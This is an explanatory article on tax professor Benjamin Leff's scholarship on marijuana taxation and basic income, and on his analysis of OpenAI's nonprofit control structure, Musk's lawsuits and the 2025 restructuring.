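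In *Tax Planning for Marijuana Dealers*, Leff proposed that marijuana sellers operate as nonprofits, since a tax-exempt shop would not need the deductions. He argued that sellers could qualify as social welfare organizations. He did not think they could qualify as charities, because the IRS denies charity status to organizations with an illegal purpose, a policy he thought was probably right. Philip Hackney, another tax professor, replied that the same objection applies to social welfare organizations. In 2016 Leff wrote about stores owned by independent government entities, which are exempt under a different section of the tax code. His 2021 article, *Marijuana Taxation*, covered the taxation of the drug more generally.

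Section 280E does not apply to Schedule III drugs, so sellers of any marijuana the government moves to that schedule can deduct rent and wages like other shops. The nonprofit route would then lose most of its appeal, since the owners would be giving up their profits to avoid a tax they no longer owed.

### "EITC for All"

Leff's 2019 article *EITC for All* makes what its subtitle calls a "compromise proposal" on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It starts from the earned income tax credit (EITC), which tops up the pay of low-wage workers and gives nothing to people without earnings. The title suggests a much wider version of the credit. Leff presented the idea at conferences from 2017 to 2019, including a basic income congress in Lisbon.

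Leff had approached basic income in 2016 through an argument about its cost. A newspaper columnist had rejected the idea because paying $10,000 to each of 300 million citizens would take $3 trillion, nearly all of federal tax revenue. Daniel Hemel, a law professor, answered that the government could abolish tax breaks that the payment would make unnecessary, along with some others. Hemel found $1.119 trillion this way, enough for $3,450 a person. He would have abolished the EITC, which Leff later chose to build on.

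Leff thought that Hemel had not gone far enough, because a country that adopted a basic income could redesign the whole income tax. If everyone received $10,000 and paid an extra 20% on earnings, someone who earned $50,000 would receive $10,000 and pay the same amount in extra tax. The payment would add $10,000 to the headline cost without making that person richer. The drawback is that the same worker would keep 20 cents less of every additional dollar earned. Leff agreed with Hemel that it was "silly" to discuss basic income and tax reform without considering that effect.

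## How did Leff come to write about OpenAI, and does the argument hold?

Most of Leff's short pieces on churches, marijuana and basic income appeared on the Surly Subgroup, the tax professors' blog where he wrote in 2016 and 2017. In his first post there, he mentioned that he had been thinking about how nonprofit law interacts with "entrepreneurial" activities, including social enterprise. His CV lists a February 2020 talk that came closer to the problem OpenAI would raise. It concerned a nonprofit's agreement to sell a private equity firm the .org registry, which manages internet addresses ending in .org.

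In 2023 Leff began writing for the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog, which launched in 2007 (TaxProf Blog, 2007). The blog covers all of nonprofit law, and its posts that winter discussed topics such as new rules for donor-advised funds and the New York attorney general's trial of the National Rifle Association. Leff posted about OpenAI around December 6, 2023, less than three weeks after the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The text of that post has not been found, so the only available source for his views on OpenAI is one later essay.

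Leff wrote *Musk's Lawsuit Ponders if Nonprofit Governance Can Protect a Social Mission* for general readers. The essay appeared on March 26, 2024, in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, about a month after Elon Musk sued OpenAI.

### The company and the crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that was supposed to develop AI for the public benefit. It raised $130 million in donations, by Leff's account, and then decided it needed more than donors would give. It created for-profit entities, and Microsoft invested billions of dollars in them.

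A chart in *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), a law review article, shows how OpenAI was structured. The charity wholly owned a management company, which controlled the business. The majority owner of the business was a holding company that belonged to the charity, employees and other investors, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

Investors also accepted a limit on their profits, which in the first round was 100 times the investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the charity would get anything above that. The operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

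On November 17, 2023, the charity's board dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and the entire staff, and almost all the employees threatened to quit. Within four days the board agreed to take him back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and donated to it, sued in a California state court in February 2024. He claimed it had abandoned its mission in order to enrich Altman, Microsoft and others.

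### Leff's argument

Leff begins by considering Altman and Microsoft separately. Altman was a disqualified person because he was the chief executive and sat on the board. If he took part in a deal with the charity, his return could not be excessive compared with what an outsider would have received. Leff says it is difficult to decide whether a return is excessive, and he leaves that decision first to the independent directors, "hopefully advised by good lawyers".

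In Leff's view, Microsoft was not a disqualified person, because it was an investor in the business and did not formally control it. Its profits, however large, could therefore only be private benefit, not private inurement. The law treats private benefit more leniently, and the IRS cannot tax the recipient for it.

The IRS uses the control test to decide whether a charity's joint venture with a for-profit partner produces too much private benefit. It presumes that the venture serves charitable purposes if the charity has enough control over it, and that it doesn't if the for-profit partner has too much. The test developed in the 1990s, when for-profit chains were forming joint ventures with nonprofit hospitals. The IRS set it out in Revenue Ruling 98-15, the hospital ruling on Leff's 2019 syllabus. The ruling compares two imaginary hospital ventures, and OpenAI as it stood in 2023 looks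 much more like the one the IRS approved.

| | Venture the IRS approved | Venture the IRS rejected | OpenAI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the venture's board | The charity picks 3 of 5 directors | The charity picks 3 of 6 | The charity controls the business through a company it wholly owns |
| Duty in the documents | Charitable purposes override profit | None | The mission takes precedence over profit |
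| Who runs it | An unrelated company | A subsidiary of the for-profit partner | Altman, who answers to the charity's board |

Two court cases addressed the middle ground. In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999), a charity shared control of a surgery center equally with a for-profit partner, whose affiliate managed the center under a long contract. The Tax Court decided that the charity had given up effective control and did not qualify for exemption. St. David's, a nonprofit hospital system in Texas, also had only half the votes in its venture but had negotiated other protections, including the power to remove the venture's chief executive. In 2003 a federal appeals court found the evidence of control too mixed to decide the case without a trial, and a jury later decided in favor of St. David's.

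Leff says OpenAI's lawyers gave the charity's independent directors unambiguous control of the business because of the control test. He thinks the structure is lawful as long as those directors have the final say. The board had just removed Altman over Microsoft's obvious objection, and Leff calls the board's authority to do that "the clearest evidence" that the structure was proper.

The test does not depend on whether Microsoft's deal was good for the charity. As Leff points out, the law relies on disinterested private people to decide what is in the public interest, with very little oversight from regulators. In 2015 he defended the same reliance on independent directors, but he was willing to relax the requirement of formal control when an investment was a small part of a charity's work. At OpenAI the business was nearly all of the charity's work, so there was a stronger reason to insist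 on control.

Leff concludes that existing law is broadly right. He thinks the IRS and the states should enforce the inurement rule vigorously, and that the private benefit rule should mostly defer to independent directors who control the venture. He is not sure the law has "any obvious failing". But he does not clear Altman, and suggests that the IRS or a state attorney general might look into the inurement question.

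### Did the directors really control the business?

Leff raised the main objection himself. The directors "almost immediately changed course", rehired Altman and resigned, which made him wonder whether the control test gives too much weight to who sits on the board and too little to who has the power. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that the directors had changed their minds about what was best for OpenAI, and did not choose between the two.

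In January, Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, had already asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit side now had effective control of the charity. It pointed out that investors had pressed for Altman's return and that Microsoft had then gained a board observer's seat. The employees who threatened to leave also had a financial interest in the outcome, because Altman's dismissal had put at risk a planned sale of their shares at an $86 billion valuation. If the investigation confirmed its suspicion, Public Citizen wanted the state to dissolve the charity and give its assets to another one.

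Leff partly answers this in his essay. He expected the structure to keep passing the test because the new board would still have a majority of financially independent members, even if Altman had "hand picked" them, as Musk alleged. OpenAI's bylaws give this view some support. Only directors could elect or remove other directors, according to Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*, so neither Microsoft nor the staff had any legal power to replace the board, and the directors could have refused to go.

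It is less clear what they would have had left to control. A board that keeps its legal powers but loses the whole staff to the company's largest investor can do little for its mission. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, treats Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its original commitments.

The best defense of Leff is that bargaining power can't be the test of control. Any important partner can threaten to walk away, so if that counted, hardly any charity could work with a large company. The judges in *Redlands* looked beyond the number of votes, but they found a long management contract, and Microsoft had no contract to manage OpenAI. Leff's position therefore seems sound as a reading of current law. It is a weaker answer to his original question of whether donors can rely on a structure like this one to protect a mission.

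The dismissal is Leff's clearest evidence of independent control, but it is also weaker evidence than he suggests. Before the crisis, three of the six directors were paid executives, according to Fast Company Middle East, and all three independent directors voted to remove Altman. Three votes were not a majority, so the independent directors seem to have needed the vote of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who helped them remove Altman and then changed sides.

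Three other specialists in charity law put less weight on structure. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) agree with Leff that the charity's board controlled all the entities, and think the directors who removed Altman were probably acting responsibly. But they warn that even the most careful structure achieves nothing unless directors carry out their duties, and they doubt that regulators with depleted budgets can make them do so. Horwitz also told Fortune (2024) that when the two sides of a joint venture come into conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority, and that regulators and courts have to ensure this if the board does not.

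Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz disagree with Leff mostly about how much to expect from the people in charge. Leff was "optimistic" and thought that giving disinterested directors the final decision was the best chance for real social enterprises. The other three expected protecting OpenAI's charitable purposes to be "a heroic task". The events of November 2023 fit their expectation better, although the directors did try to protect those purposes.

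### Could Microsoft count as an insider?

Leff's claim that Microsoft was not a disqualified person also looks too confident. Section 4958 of the tax code covers anyone who was "in a position to exercise substantial influence" over the charity's affairs at any time in the five years before a transaction, even without formal control. People in certain posts qualify automatically, and for everyone else the IRS weighs the facts. Leff reasons that Microsoft did not formally control the venture, but this shows only that Microsoft did not qualify automatically.

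The evidence is mixed. Microsoft helped reverse the board's choice of chief executive, one of the most important decisions a charity's board makes. Public Citizen quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who concluded that Microsoft could "tell OpenAI's board what to do" without a seat on it. But in *United Cancer Council*, the charity depended heavily on a fundraiser that had paid for its campaigns in advance, and this did not make the fundraiser an insider. Microsoft could argue that it too was just a business partner in a strong bargaining position. It gave up the observer's seat in July 2024.

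Influence that Microsoft first gained in November 2023 would not turn its earlier investments into deals with an insider. It could matter for later deals, including the October 2025 restructuring, which changed Microsoft's stake and fell well within five years of that date. If Microsoft was a disqualified person and the restructuring gave it $1 billion too much, it would owe an initial tax of $250 million and have to return the excess. There is no sign that the IRS has taken this view, and the valuation would be at least as hard to prove as the one in *Caracci*, where the IRS lost.

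Leff does not address the "substantial influence" wording in his essay, but he defines an insider as someone "in a position to influence" the nonprofit. That definition fits Microsoft's conduct in November 2023 rather well.

### Open source and the founding documents

Musk's complaint suggested that making OpenAI's products open source, so that anyone could use and change them, was essential to its mission. Leff replied that if Musk did not want to leave that decision to independent directors, the founding documents should have said so clearly. Since they contained no explicit restriction, Leff saw only a disagreement about how to pursue the mission, and under the law the directors' judgment prevails in such a disagreement.

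OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote, provides that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public when applicable". Musk could call this a promise, but "seek" and "when applicable" leave a lot of room for judgment, presumably the board's. The clause makes Leff's account of the documents incomplete but doesn't weaken his conclusion much.

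His advice to donors also has limits. A strict promise in 2015 to publish everything would have applied even if the directors later decided that publishing a particular system was dangerous. The promise might not have been permanent either. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain that a board can change a charity's purposes if it follows its bylaws and state law, which usually require notice to regulators.

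### What happened to Musk's lawsuits?

Only the IRS can enforce the federal rules on inurement and private benefit, so Musk had to rely on other law. Leff predicted that his state-law claims were "likely to be dismissed or lose on their merits". Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, shortly before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the court in that case never ruled on the claims.

Musk filed a new suit in federal court two months later, and charity claims from it went to a three-week trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages and Altman's removal from the board. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, which is close to Leff's point about the founding documents.

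The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to The Decoder's (2026) description of the verdict form, they answered only the questions about the time limit and did not decide the charity claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and said substantial evidence supported it.

Musk said he would appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit court because the result would create "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The jury was only advisory. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) said that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so an appeal would probably depend on the judge's own decision.

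Leff was therefore right that Musk would lose, but Musk lost in a different case and for a reason Leff had not mentioned. The court found that Musk had waited too long, which is little evidence for Leff's view of charity law because it could be true whether or not OpenAI kept its promises.

### The new structure

By the time of the trial, OpenAI no longer had the structure that Leff had defended. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end the charity's control of the business and have the charity focus on grants. That would have removed the feature Leff considered essential. Chan Loui and Horwitz objected in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) that the company could abandon its nonprofit purposes only under specific conditions, which probably did not exist.

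OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a revised version in October. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the new company as largely investor-owned.

The Foundation still has real powers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a statement by critics of the plan. The Foundation can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security. The critics called the resulting arrangement a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to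 the mission.

The limit to safety and security matters for Leff's argument. Under the old operating agreement, the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, as it did in the hospital venture the IRS approved. The duty to put the mission first now seems to cover fewer decisions.

The control test may also matter less than it did. The IRS developed it for ventures taxed as partnerships, because tax law treats a partnership's activities as the partners' own. A public benefit corporation is a separate taxpayer, and the IRS does not normally attribute a corporation's activities to its shareholders. The agreements with the two attorneys general may now do more to protect the mission than the test Leff relied on.

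Leff does not appear to have commented on the restructuring or the trial. His ProMarket author page, *Benjamin Leff*, still listed only the 2024 essay in August 2026. But his standard of independence is easy to apply to the new boards, at least in outline. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site very critical of the company. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026 to meet a condition of its agreement with California.

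The campaigners regard the overlap between the boards as a conflict of interest in itself. Leff asks the narrower question of whether a director has a financial stake in the decision. A person can sit on both boards without having one, so the answer depends on the pay and shares the company gives its directors. If all nine directors who sit on both boards stand to gain when the company's value rises, at most two of the Foundation's 11 directors are independent in Leff's sense. When the board dismissed Altman, three of its six directors were independent in that sense.
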